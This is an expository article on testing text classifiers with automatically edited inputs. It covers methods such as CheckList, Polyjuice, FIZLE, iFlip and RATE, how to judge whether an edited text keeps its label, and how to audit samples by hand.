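- An *invariance test* applies label-preserving edits, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline. The classifier fails if its label changes and its score moves by more than 0.1.
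- A *directional expectation test* applies an edit with a predictable effect. After the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare a classifier's outputs only with each other, so they also work on texts that nobody has labelled. In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues used them to test sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold to other companies, on airline tweets. The texts for the last two rows of the table come from templates. All figures are failure rates.

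| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

These figures are for products from 2019 and are weak evidence about what the same companies sell now. They still show how much an ordinary test can miss. A BERT classifier in the same study correctly classified 91.5% of the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of the sentences that ended in "but it wasn't" or a similar phrase.

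The grid may have helped more than the templates. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a classifier of duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 significant bugs. Those given a list of abilities to consider wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs. Those who also had templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 bugs, although each of their tests contained about 198 sentences instead of 5. Each group had only six people, so the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 may be due to chance. A Microsoft team that already tested its product extensively also found many unknown bugs in a session of about five hours.

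Templates usually produce monotonous text. The 24 reviews above are short and share one structure, so a classifier could handle all of them and still fail on a sentence like "My kids, for once, didn't ask to leave". Perturbing real tweets avoids this, but someone has to program each perturbation.

### Filling in a hidden word

Testers can use a *masked language model* to suggest words. Such a model learns to predict missing words from the words around them. Given a sentence with a gap, it returns a ranked list of candidates. If a tester hides "great" in "It is great for kids", the model will suggest words that often appear in that position, probably "good" and "fun" but also "bad".

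The model fills gaps with words that fit the sentence, whether or not they preserve its meaning. For "I really ___ the flight", CheckList's model produced "enjoyed", "liked" and "loved", but also "regret". A person has to sort these words before using them. Sorting is unnecessary for a sentence like "This is a good ___", where almost any noun leaves the sentiment positive.

Replacing several words separately can produce nonsense. In *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2021) show that masked substitution turned "1st time burnt pizza was horrible" into "1st time burnt house was destroyed". Models that fill a longer gap drift even further from the original text. When Wu and colleagues hid "for kids", the T5 model generated "idea" and "to meet you" as replacements. "It is great to meet you" is good English but no longer a review. T5's input did not include the hidden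 words, so it could not stay close to them.

### Generators trained on pairs

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice to fix this by showing the generator the whole original sentence. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, including some that Gardner, Kaushik and their colleagues had collected. Each pair had one of eight codes for the kind of change it contained, including *negation*, *quantifier* (changing "a dog" to "three dogs"), *insert*, *delete* and *shuffle* (swapping phrases around).

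A user supplies a sentence and can add a code, mark where the change should go, or leave both choices to the model. Polyjuice discards outputs that GPT-2 rates as much less probable than the original, since they are often nonsense. The remaining outputs vary in ways that human editors tend to miss. For "It is great for kids", Polyjuice returned "It is not great for kids", "It is great for no one" and "It is scary for kids", as well as versions that stay positive, such as "It is great for any audience".

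But the codes describe a change of wording, and the same change can affect the correct label in one task and not in another, so someone must label the results. Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers to do this and to reject clumsy sentences. They then built contrast sets from the texts whose label had changed, discarding the 40% to 63% of labelled texts, depending on the task, that had kept their original label. The resulting sets were about as hard as those written by experts. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.9% for sentiment and from 91.6% to 72.3% for natural language inference. Making the sets took around 70% less human effort than writing the texts by hand.

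Polyjuice was erratic without people to select its outputs. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues used it on full IMDb reviews, it changed the classifier's label 96.9% of the time, but its outputs had little in common with the reviews. In McAleese and Keane (2024), *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, it changed the label of only 35% of short film-review sentences, even with the negation code. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports having to delete stray placeholders for blanks from some outputs.

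Madaan and colleagues steered GPT-2 without retraining it. Their method, GYC, adjusts the model's internal activations until it reproduces the original text, then adjusts them further to bring about a chosen change. It maximises

$$\lambda_p L_p + \lambda_r L_r + \lambda_H L_H,$$

where $L_p$ rewards closeness to the original, $L_r$ rewards the chosen change (a new sentiment, say) and $L_H$ rewards variety. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between them, so a user who wants more labels to change has to accept texts that are less like the original. GYC turned "I am very disappointed with the service" into "I am very pleased to get a good service". It was less reliable with other instructions. When the researchers set it to change the place in "My friend lives in beautiful London", one of the outputs was "My friend lives in gorgeous London".

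### FIZLE: prompting a language model

Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could write label-changing edits, because it would usually have to be able to do the task already. Large language models can do many such tasks. In 2024, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether these models could also write the edits from instructions, without examples or further training. Their pipeline, FIZLE, has three prompts.

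The *direct prompt* contains the text, the task, the classifier's label and a new label, with instructions to the language model to make minimal changes that switch the text to the new label. For the running example, the model might return "It is awful for kids" or something longer, such as "It is dull and far too scary for kids".

The *two-step prompt* tells the model first to list the words that caused the classifier's label, then to change as few of those words as possible. If the original text is "It is great for kids" and the model lists only "great", it can write "It is awful for kids" but not "It is great for no one", because "kids" isn't on the list.

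The third prompt, for label-preserving edits, begins "You are a robustness checker for a machine learning algorithm" and instructs the model to make the text harder for a classifier while keeping the correct label. A good answer might be "Adults will be bored, but it is great for kids".

The researchers used the direct and two-step prompts in their first experiment. The classifiers were three copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, each fine-tuned on one dataset: IMDb film reviews (two labels), AG News articles (four topics) or the SNLI inference dataset (three labels). For each altered text, the researchers recorded whether the classifier's label changed and how far the text had moved from the original. They measured similarity of meaning by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, where higher values mean more similar. They measured the size of the edit as

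$$\frac{\text{lev}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)},$$

the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. "It is great for kids" has 20 characters. Replacing "great" with "awful" takes five substitutions, so the distance is 5/20 = 0.25. Adding "not" and a space gives 4/24, or about 0.17.

In the table, each percentage is the share of texts whose label changed. The brackets give the similarity, then the edit distance.

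| Generator | IMDb | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 99.6% (0.87, 0.23) | 84.4% (0.65, 0.28) | 78.0% (0.88, 0.15) |
| GPT-4, two-step | 97.2% (0.89, 0.14) | 82.4% (0.65, 0.23) | 73.6% (0.88, 0.15) |
| GPT-4o, direct | 99.6% (0.72, 0.56) | 90.1% (0.41, 0.55) | 79.4% (0.90, 0.16) |
| GPT-4o, two-step | 93.6% (0.85, 0.39) | 62.5% (0.74, 0.19) | 66.6% (0.92, 0.09) |
| Llama 2 13B, direct | 66.7% (0.52, 0.72) | 37.6% (0.58, 0.61) | 60.0% (0.55, 0.62) |
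| BAE | 79.6% (0.99, 0.04) | 25.0% (0.97, 0.06) | 74.4% (0.95, 0.05) |

The researchers wanted explanations, so these percentages count every changed label as a success for the generator. But when an edit really does change the correct label, a changed prediction means that the classifier responded correctly. GPT-4's 99.6% on IMDb therefore suggests that DistilBERT handles blunt reversals of a film review well, and a tester would be more interested in the remaining 0.4%. Where the predicted label stayed the same, either the classifier missed a real change or the language model failed to make one, and the percentage doesn't separate the two cases.

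The last row shows the opposite problem. BAE, an attack that uses masked-word substitution to fool a classifier, changed 79.6% of the IMDb labels while altering about 4% of the characters. Such light editing rarely turns a long review from positive to negative, so the classifier probably mislabeled many of the altered reviews.

### Changing the label or keeping the edit small

For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the direct prompt changed more labels than the two-step prompt in every case, usually with larger edits. The clearest example is GPT-4o on news articles. With the direct prompt, it changed 90.1% of the labels, but the altered articles had a similarity of only 0.41 to the originals, which suggests that it often wrote a new article on another topic. With the two-step prompt, it changed 62.5% of the labels, and the similarity was 0.74.

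This trade-off depends partly on the task. A negative review may need only a few new adjectives to become positive, but turning a report on a football match into business news means replacing most of its content. A weak generator can also rewrite much of a text without producing the new label. Llama 2, for example, made the largest edits in the table but changed fewer labels than GPT-4.

If a language model rewrites half of a text, the tester can't attribute a failure to one change. However, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits tend to be simplistic. They generated looser rewrites, which sometimes improved sentiment classifiers more than hand-written edits did when used as training data. Small edits may still be better for testing, since variety matters more in training data, but the result suggests that one-word swaps will cover few of the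 ways people write.

The two-step prompt was meant to keep edits small by concentrating them on the influential words. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus et al., 2025) later tested it on AG News with a small model, Llama 3 8B. For 64.5% of the articles, the model's list of influential words included some that did not appear in the text. *FITCF* instead took the words from *attribution methods*, which estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's label, and added worked examples to the prompt.

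With the larger Qwen2.5 72B, this raised the share of changed labels on AG News from 21.5% to between 39% and 77%, depending on the attribution method. The largest gain again came with the largest edits. The variant that reached 77% had an average edit distance of 0.99, counted in words relative to the original's length, compared with about 0.34 for the others. The same language model wrote the texts and classified them, so a changed label shows only that the model's classification was consistent with its own rewriting.

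FIZLE's results also varied by task when other researchers, McAleese and Keane, used it with GPT-4 Turbo to alter texts for two BERT classifiers. The direct prompt changed 88% of labels on short film-review sentences but only 42% on a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. The two-step prompt changed 85% and 26%. A method called CLOSS, which combines masked-word substitution with the classifier's gradients, changed 96% and 99%, though its texts read less naturally on both tasks. CLOSS needs white-box access and searches for whatever changes the label, so its higher figures don't make it a better source of test pairs.

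### Harder texts with the same label

In their second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the third prompt to write contrast sets. Because nobody would label the results, they made only label-preserving edits and assumed that the original label still applied. Their sets are therefore a different kind of test from the expert sets of Gardner and colleagues, in which the edits change the label.

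DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 84.8% on the 488 expert edits of IMDb reviews. The table shows its accuracy on the sets from language models, along with the size of the edits on SNLI.

| Source of the texts | IMDb accuracy | SNLI accuracy | SNLI edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 93.4% | 86.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8% | 57.4% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 92.7% | 73.0% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 80.6% | 0.24 |
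| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 74.3% | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 87.3% | 63.9% | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84.8% | 48.6% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.8% | 72.8% | 0.16 |

GPT-4o was instructed to make the film reviews harder to classify, but DistilBERT classified them more accurately than the originals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these texts may be too easy to be useful. DistilBERT labelled both the original and the altered review correctly in 93.2% of pairs. Only about 0.2% of pairs went from right to wrong, while about 2% went from wrong to right, apparently because GPT-4o had made some reviews clearer. On AG News, no generator changed accuracy by more than two percentage points.

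The much more dramatic fall in the SNLI column, to 48.6%, comes from Llama 2 13B, which made the largest edits, and nobody checked whether the original labels were still correct afterward. The figure therefore doesn't prove that DistilBERT breaks down under small changes. An edit can easily change the correct inference label. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is making music", but not "A man is making music outdoors". If a language model adds "outdoors" and the classifier correctly withdraws its label, the experiment still records that as an error.

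Edits that change a pair's correct label can lower measured accuracy even if the classifier performs just as well. As a rough calculation, suppose DistilBERT were as accurate on the altered pairs as on the originals, with its errors spread evenly over the two wrong labels. If the edits had changed the correct label in 47% of the pairs, its measured accuracy would fall to about 49%. The true share of such pairs may be far lower. Edit size doesn't fully explain the falls in accuracy either, since GPT-3.5 produced the second-largest fall with some of the smallest edits. The experiment doesn't show how much of each fall is due to the classifier and how much to the generator.

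The same study's comparison with Polyjuice also needs a correction. The study copied Polyjuice's results from Wu and colleagues, who had tested different classifiers. For the inference task, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the model's 72.3% accuracy on the contrast set with its 86.5% accuracy on a general development set. The model's accuracy on the original texts in the contrast set's pairs was 91.6%, so Polyjuice's texts lowered accuracy by 19.3 points, not 14.2.

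All of these generators are now old, and a current model would probably follow the instructions better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that commercial models change often and then disappear, so a pipeline built on one is hard to repeat. A tester should save the altered texts, since they remain usable after the model that wrote them is no longer available.

### Trying again with feedback

FIZLE generates each text once and keeps whatever comes back. Newer methods check the result and try again. In January 2026, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, introduced a loop called iFlip, which works as follows:

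1. The generator, a language model, receives the original text $x$, the classifier's label $y$ and a target label $\tilde{y}$, and writes a candidate $\tilde{x}_0$.
2. The classifier labels the candidate. If the label is $\tilde{y}$, the loop stops and returns the text.
3. Otherwise the generator receives its last attempt with some feedback $f_k$ and writes a new version, $\tilde{x}_k = G(x, \tilde{x}_{k-1}, y, \tilde{y}, f_k)$. The loop returns to step 2 until it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

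The feedback can be the classifier's score, a list of influential words from an attribution method, or a written critique by the language model itself. The score is available with black-box access, while some attribution methods need the classifier's gradients.

The researchers tested iFlip on BERT classifiers for the three datasets used for FIZLE. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, FIZLE's direct prompt changed 92.4% of IMDb labels and 41.6% of AG News labels, while iFlip with written critiques changed 99.6% and 90.0%. Similarity rose slightly on IMDb, from 0.87 to 0.90, but fell from 0.71 to 0.53 on AG News, where iFlip mostly traded similarity for more changed labels. Across all their experiments, the researchers report an average relative gain of 78.8% in changed labels, with a 4.95% loss of similarity.

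The feedback seems to contribute less than the retrying. The researchers ran the loop with a smaller generator, OLMo2 7B, and varied what it received after a failed attempt. The figures show the share of labels that changed.

| Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one attempt | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| Loop without feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
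| Loop with random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Loop with influential words (SHAP, an attribution method) | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Loop with written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Most of the improvement over FIZLE did not require feedback. Pointing the generator to randomly chosen words worked about as well as pointing it to the influential ones, and better when the generator edited the first sentence of an SNLI pair. Stopping at the first success also helped, because further rounds sometimes undid a successful edit.

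In a very small study, three participants rated their satisfaction with altered versions of ten news articles on a six-point scale. They preferred the versions from iFlip with critiques (5.1 on average) to those from FIZLE (2.9). However, they judged the texts as explanations, not as test cases.

A more basic problem for a stress test is that the loop stops when the classifier under test gives the target label. If the edit changed the correct label to the target, the classifier is therefore certain to pass that pair. If it did not, the loop has found an error in the way an attack would. Suppose a classifier wrongly changes its label on 5% of harmless rewordings. Over 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such error is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 56%. A tester who saw only the final text would greatly overestimate how often the classifier makes this mistake. Gardner and colleagues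 kept models away from their editors for a similar reason.

The loop becomes useful for testing if something other than the classifier under test decides when to stop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest adding a second model, perhaps a small one, to judge the label of each altered text. They also propose having language models write many pairs to find roughly where a classifier fails, then having people write careful ones in those areas. Either way, someone still has to confirm that each altered text has the label the test assigns to it.

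## Checking that an altered text is a fair test

A tester can count a flip as a failure only if they know the correct label of the altered text. With label-preserving edits, testers often assume the original label still applies, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with FIZLE's harder texts. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives two small edits that break this assumption. "This movie is great" is positive, but "This movie is supposed to be great" is not. In natural language inference, changing the second sentence from "The lady has three children" to "The lady has many children" can mean the first sentence no longer implies it. A classifier that changed its label in both cases would be right, but a test that kept the old labels would record two failures.

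An edit meant to change a text's label may also change the text only partly. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3 70B was asked to turn a baseball report into business news. It wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" and that his team had ended a losing streak in the stock market. It would be harsh to mark a classifier wrong for labelling this text as sport.

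Even if the label is right, the edit may have changed something it was meant to leave alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews so that those starting with a vowel started with a consonant, and vice versa. In one review full of typing errors, GPT-4o also corrected the errors. If a classifier's output then changes, the tester can't tell whether the first letter or the spelling caused it. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", which altered the meaning as well as the first letter.

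*VoirDire* (2026), which presents a method for combining the verdicts of several language models, acknowledges that a rewrite can pass a set of checks and still have a wrong label or unintended changes. Most checks look for a wrong label. Unintended changes need a different remedy, such as the one Reber and colleagues propose.

### What similarity and edit size miss

The checks that take the least effort compare the two texts by formula. They can give the same score to an edit that keeps the label and one that reverses it. "It is super for kids" and "It is awful for kids" are each five character substitutions away from "It is great for kids", so both have a normalized edit distance of 0.25.

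Measures of meaning, which give identical texts a score of 1, do little better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to edit film reviews so that the model's own label would change. With a two-step prompt adapted from FIZLE, Llama 3.1 70B changed its label on 89.4% of the reviews, yet the edited reviews had an average similarity of 0.98 to the originals. A tester who assumed that any score above 0.95 meant the same meaning would therefore accept many reviews whose verdict had been reversed. Most of a long review describes the plot and the cast, which stay the same when the verdict changes. On an inference task, the same model and prompt changed 87.3% of labels, with an average similarity of only 0.70.

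These measures are still useful for rejecting rewrites that replaced half of the text. They just can't supply the label.

Balashankar and colleagues trained a model to predict an altered text's label from the original text, its label and the altered text. They trained it on 100 pairs that people had labelled and used it to label 900 more, which they added to a sentiment classifier's training data. The classifier's error rate on IMDb reviews fell from 9.2% to 7.2%. When they instead assumed that every edit except a negation kept the original label, the resulting wrong labels raised the error rate to 11.3%. The benefit for testing is less clear. When they used the automatically labelled texts to estimate error rates on CheckList's tests, the estimates were not significantly better than those from the human-labelled pairs alone.

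### A second model as judge

Testers can also use a general language model to label the altered text. They should give the model the text and the possible labels, but not the generator's target label.

Wang and colleagues studied which model to choose. Five language models altered news articles, film reviews and inference pairs, using FIZLE and a similar method. Fifteen models then judged the results, and 90 people labelled a sample of 45 texts for each combination of generator, method and dataset. For the texts that Llama 3 70B altered using FIZLE, the table shows the share that each judge considered to have a new label.

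| Judge | News | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.4% | 42.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B itself | 62.6% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Phi-4 | 63.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% |
| Mistral Large | 52.8% | 73.6% | 70.2% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the task | 46.2% | 79.2% | 68.6% |

On film reviews, Llama 3 70B approved twice as many of its own edits as people did. Across the whole study, the best judges were models that had not been fine-tuned on the dataset and came from a different family than the generator. They came closest to the human result about twice as often as they came furthest from it. Fine-tuned judges from other families came furthest about twice as often as they came closest, even though one of them, BERT, was the most accurate judge on ordinary news articles. A fine-tuned judge may also have learned the same shortcuts as the classifier under test, since both were trained on similar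 data.

Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from the human judgments. People said the label had changed in 100% of the inference pairs, for every generator and both methods, which is hard to believe. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the participants. The study also compares only the overall share of texts judged to have a new label, so a judge could match the human figure while disagreeing about which texts had changed.

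Choosing a judge from another family helps because related models tend to make the same mistakes, but unrelated models often do too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture by about 8. Accurate models agreed more in their errors even when they shared neither.

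Newer models show the same tendency. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek grade texts against written criteria. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have.

The judge should differ from both the classifier under test and the generator. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10 of 100 altered texts and the judge makes the same mistake on 6 of them. The test treats the judge's labels as correct, so it finds only 4 of the 10 errors.

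Two reasonable judges can also give quite different results. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 rejected 6 of 250 paraphrases (2.4%) for changing the meaning, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 20 (8.0%).

### When the classifier writes its own test

If the classifier is a general language model, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives reasons not to have the same model write the altered texts. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested whether seven language models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, could edit an input so that their own answer would change.

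They chose three tasks with few enough possible inputs to test every one. In one, the model read a person's age and level of education and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 possible people. The other tasks were to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million (1,600 possible houses) and whether a patient had heart disease (1,936 possible patients). Each model classified every input, which showed exactly where its answer changed. The researchers then asked each model to edit every input to get the other answer, and submitted the edited version to the same model in a new conversation.

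Without further instructions, the models made large edits that nearly always changed the answer. On the income task, the edits did so 97.1% of the time on average. But across all tasks, only 2.9% of the edits were the smallest that would have worked. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest one available 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

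When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models often made changes too small to alter the answer. On the income task, the answer now changed only 36.3% of the time, and across all tasks 14.9% of the edits were the smallest that would have worked. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so unstable answers don't explain the failures. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, since the reasoning models could compare the sizes of edits almost perfectly. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers before choosing an edit raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

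Larger models do better on ordinary text. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits to film reviews, and the share of edits that changed the model's own label rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, averaged over three prompts. The two results are compatible, because a film review has recognisable words to replace, whereas nothing in a person's age indicates where a model's cut-off lies. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on the results of thousands of edited prompts, which made the models better at predicting how new edits would affect their own answers. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt instead.

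In these studies, an edit succeeds if it changes the model's answer, whether or not the correct answer changes. This creates a problem if the classifier under test also writes the pairs. Its large edits produce easy cases, which it is likely to get right. Its small edits often leave its label unchanged, and the tester can't tell whether the classifier missed a real change or the edit was too slight to matter. For example, if an edit lowers someone's age from 45 to 44, keeping the same label is usually correct.

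If the same model writes the altered texts and classifies them, one misunderstanding can affect both steps. A model that treats "three children" and "many children" as interchangeable may make the swap as a harmless edit, then give both texts the same label and pass the test. A different model should write the texts, and neither model should decide the correct labels.

### Auditing a sample by hand

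The judge also needs checking, so people read a sample of the pairs. In *EST-PRM* (2026), a stress test for models that grade mathematical reasoning, three annotators independently checked 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of edit or the score given by the model being tested. If they had known that the model failed on a solution, they might have looked harder for a flaw in that solution. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among solutions padded with extra steps, 3.6% were invalid, and the researchers removed invalid items before calculating their results.

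Other edits do much more damage. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) added typing errors to prompts and had people check whether the meaning and key information survived. Both survived in 88.3% of prompts at the lowest error rate, but only 63.3% at the highest. When the edits imitated people writing English as a second language, both survived in 60% to 73% of prompts. Testers who assumed all these edits were harmless would blame the model for many errors caused by damaged prompts.

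An audit should sample each type of edit separately. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) checked 381 of 38,692 altered texts, enough to estimate the overall share of valid edits to within five percentage points. But 34 methods had produced those texts, so an even split would give about 11 texts per method, too few to reliably identify a method that produces many invalid edits.

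*Brittlebench* (2026) instead took 35 examples for each combination of dataset and edit type. This is still a small sample. If all 35 turn out to be valid, the true share of invalid edits could be as high as 8%, since

$$(1 - 0.08)^{35} \approx 0.05,$$

which means that a sample of 35 would miss every invalid edit about one time in twenty. Each example received three human ratings. The researchers also mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases, which show whether annotators are paying attention.

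In *Brittlebench*, the language model judge agreed with people on 94% of the examples. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the edits were valid. If 94% of edits are valid, a judge that approves everything is right 94% of the time but finds no bad edits. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.678 on the five-point rating scale.

Auditors should check the pairs that the judge approved especially carefully. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of paraphrases that mislead image-analysis models, compared a language model's ratings of 310 paraphrases with human labels. Of the 100 paraphrases the model rated 3 or 4 out of 5, it wrongly rejected only four. Most of its mistakes were paraphrases that it wrongly gave the top rating.

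Some texts have no single correct label, and even careful readers disagree about them. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55. A majority vote produces a label but hides the disagreement. Rao and Callison-Burch report results separately for items on which all human raters agreed and items on which they split. A tester could do the same, and count a flip as an error only where people agree on both the original and the altered text. It also helps to have people label the originals. In the IMDb contrast set by Gardner and colleagues, people were almost equally accurate on both versions, so the edits had not made the reviews noticeably harder to judge.

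### RATE: rewriting twice

None of these checks deals with a language model that also corrects errors in every text it rewrites. Correcting the spelling doesn't change the label, so a judge who looks only at the label will approve the pair. Better instructions may not help either, since GPT-4o corrected typing errors even after Reber and colleagues had told it to change nothing beyond the requested edit. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) consider perfect counterfactual texts impossible to generate in practice and treat rewrites as approximations.

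Rewrites are imperfect, and RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) is designed to cancel out their side effects. Reber and colleagues built it to measure how much an attribute of a language model's reply, such as its length, affects the score given by a *reward model*. Developers use these scores to train the language model to give better replies.

Let $W$ be 1 if a reply has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $R(X, Y)$ be the score for reply $Y$ to prompt $X$. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of the reply that differ only in the attribute. The average effect of the attribute is

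$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))].$$

Only one of the two versions exists. The obvious solution is to have a language model write the other and compare it with the original, but then any side effects of rewriting appear on one side only. RATE has the language model rewrite the reply to the opposite value of $W$, then rewrite the result back again. It compares these two rewrites and ignores the original's score. Let $y_i'$ be the first rewrite of reply $i$ and $y_i''$ the rewrite of that rewrite. RATE always subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, so the difference for reply $i$ is

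$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(x_i, y_i'') - R(x_i, y_i') & \text{if the original has the attribute} \\ R(x_i, y_i') - R(x_i, y_i'') & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

and the estimate of the average effect is the mean of these differences, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i$.

In the example of the review full of typing errors, the attribute is starting with a vowel, which should not affect the score.

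| Text | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite gives $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels, but the difference between the two rewrites is $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. Let $\xi$ stand for everything that rewriting might change by accident, such as spelling or tone.

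- *The side effects don't depend on the direction of rewriting.* After a rewrite, $\xi$ has the same distribution whether the language model was adding the attribute or removing it.
- *The side effects are additive.* The score is the sum of one part that depends on $\xi$ and another that depends on the attribute and everything rewriting leaves alone.

Write $a_1$ and $a_0$ for the second part of the score with and without the attribute, and $r(\xi)$ for the part due to side effects. For a reply that has the attribute, a single rewrite gives

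$$[a_1 + r(\xi_{\text{original}})] - [a_0 + r(\xi')],$$

while RATE gives

$$[a_1 + r(\xi'')] - [a_0 + r(\xi')].$$

Since $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, the last terms cancel on average and leave $a_1 - a_0$, the true effect, even if the language model makes different accidental changes each time. The estimate's typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The experiments compare RATE with a single rewrite and with a naive method, which subtracts the average score of texts without the attribute from the average score of texts with it. In the first experiment, the researchers added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more errors, the other two methods increasingly seemed to show that starting with a vowel lowered the score, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

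A second experiment replaced the reward model with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and measured the effect of a review's length, which should also be about zero. In samples of about 9,000 IMDb reviews, the researchers raised the share of long reviews from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and lowered it from 50% to 0% among negative ones. The naive estimate changed greatly, while RATE's barely changed. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became increasingly negative. A third experiment, on 5,148 replies, measured the effect of helpfulness, which should be positive. As the researchers made helpful replies more likely to be complex, the naive estimate rose and RATE's stayed nearly constant.

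Rewriting each text once works reasonably well if equal numbers of the original texts have and lack the attribute, and the two groups are equally untidy. Spelling corrections made during rewriting then raise the scores of texts with the attribute as often as those of texts without it, so their effects tend to cancel out. This doesn't happen if the tester only adds the attribute or only removes it.

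The choice of method also affected conclusions about real reward models. Developers had designed one model to have less of another's preference for long replies, but the improvement appeared smaller when measured with RATE than with the naive method. The extra rewrite is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

### When the assumptions fail, and what carries over to classifiers

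Rewriting in one direction can be harder than in the other. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the quality of simple rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. This makes the first assumption doubtful for such rewrites, though it doesn't prove that the side effects differed. One of RATE's examples shows how they might differ. To make a sentence about vegetables negative, GPT-4o only changed "popular choices" to "unpopular choices". To make it positive again, it wrote that the vegetables "offer unique and exciting options!" If positive rewrites regularly gain an exclamation mark and negative ones don't, RATE's estimate of the effect of sentiment will include the effect of exclamation marks.

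Additivity fails if a side effect changes the output more for some texts than for others. This is almost certain to happen with a classifier's score because the score can't go above 1. Suppose that correcting the spelling adds 1 to the log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. A score of 0.50 then rises to 0.73, but a score of 0.95 rises only to 0.98. A tester with access to scores can reduce the problem by calculating RATE on the log-odds. If the tester has only labels, the same correction changes the output only for texts near the threshold, so the proof doesn't apply.

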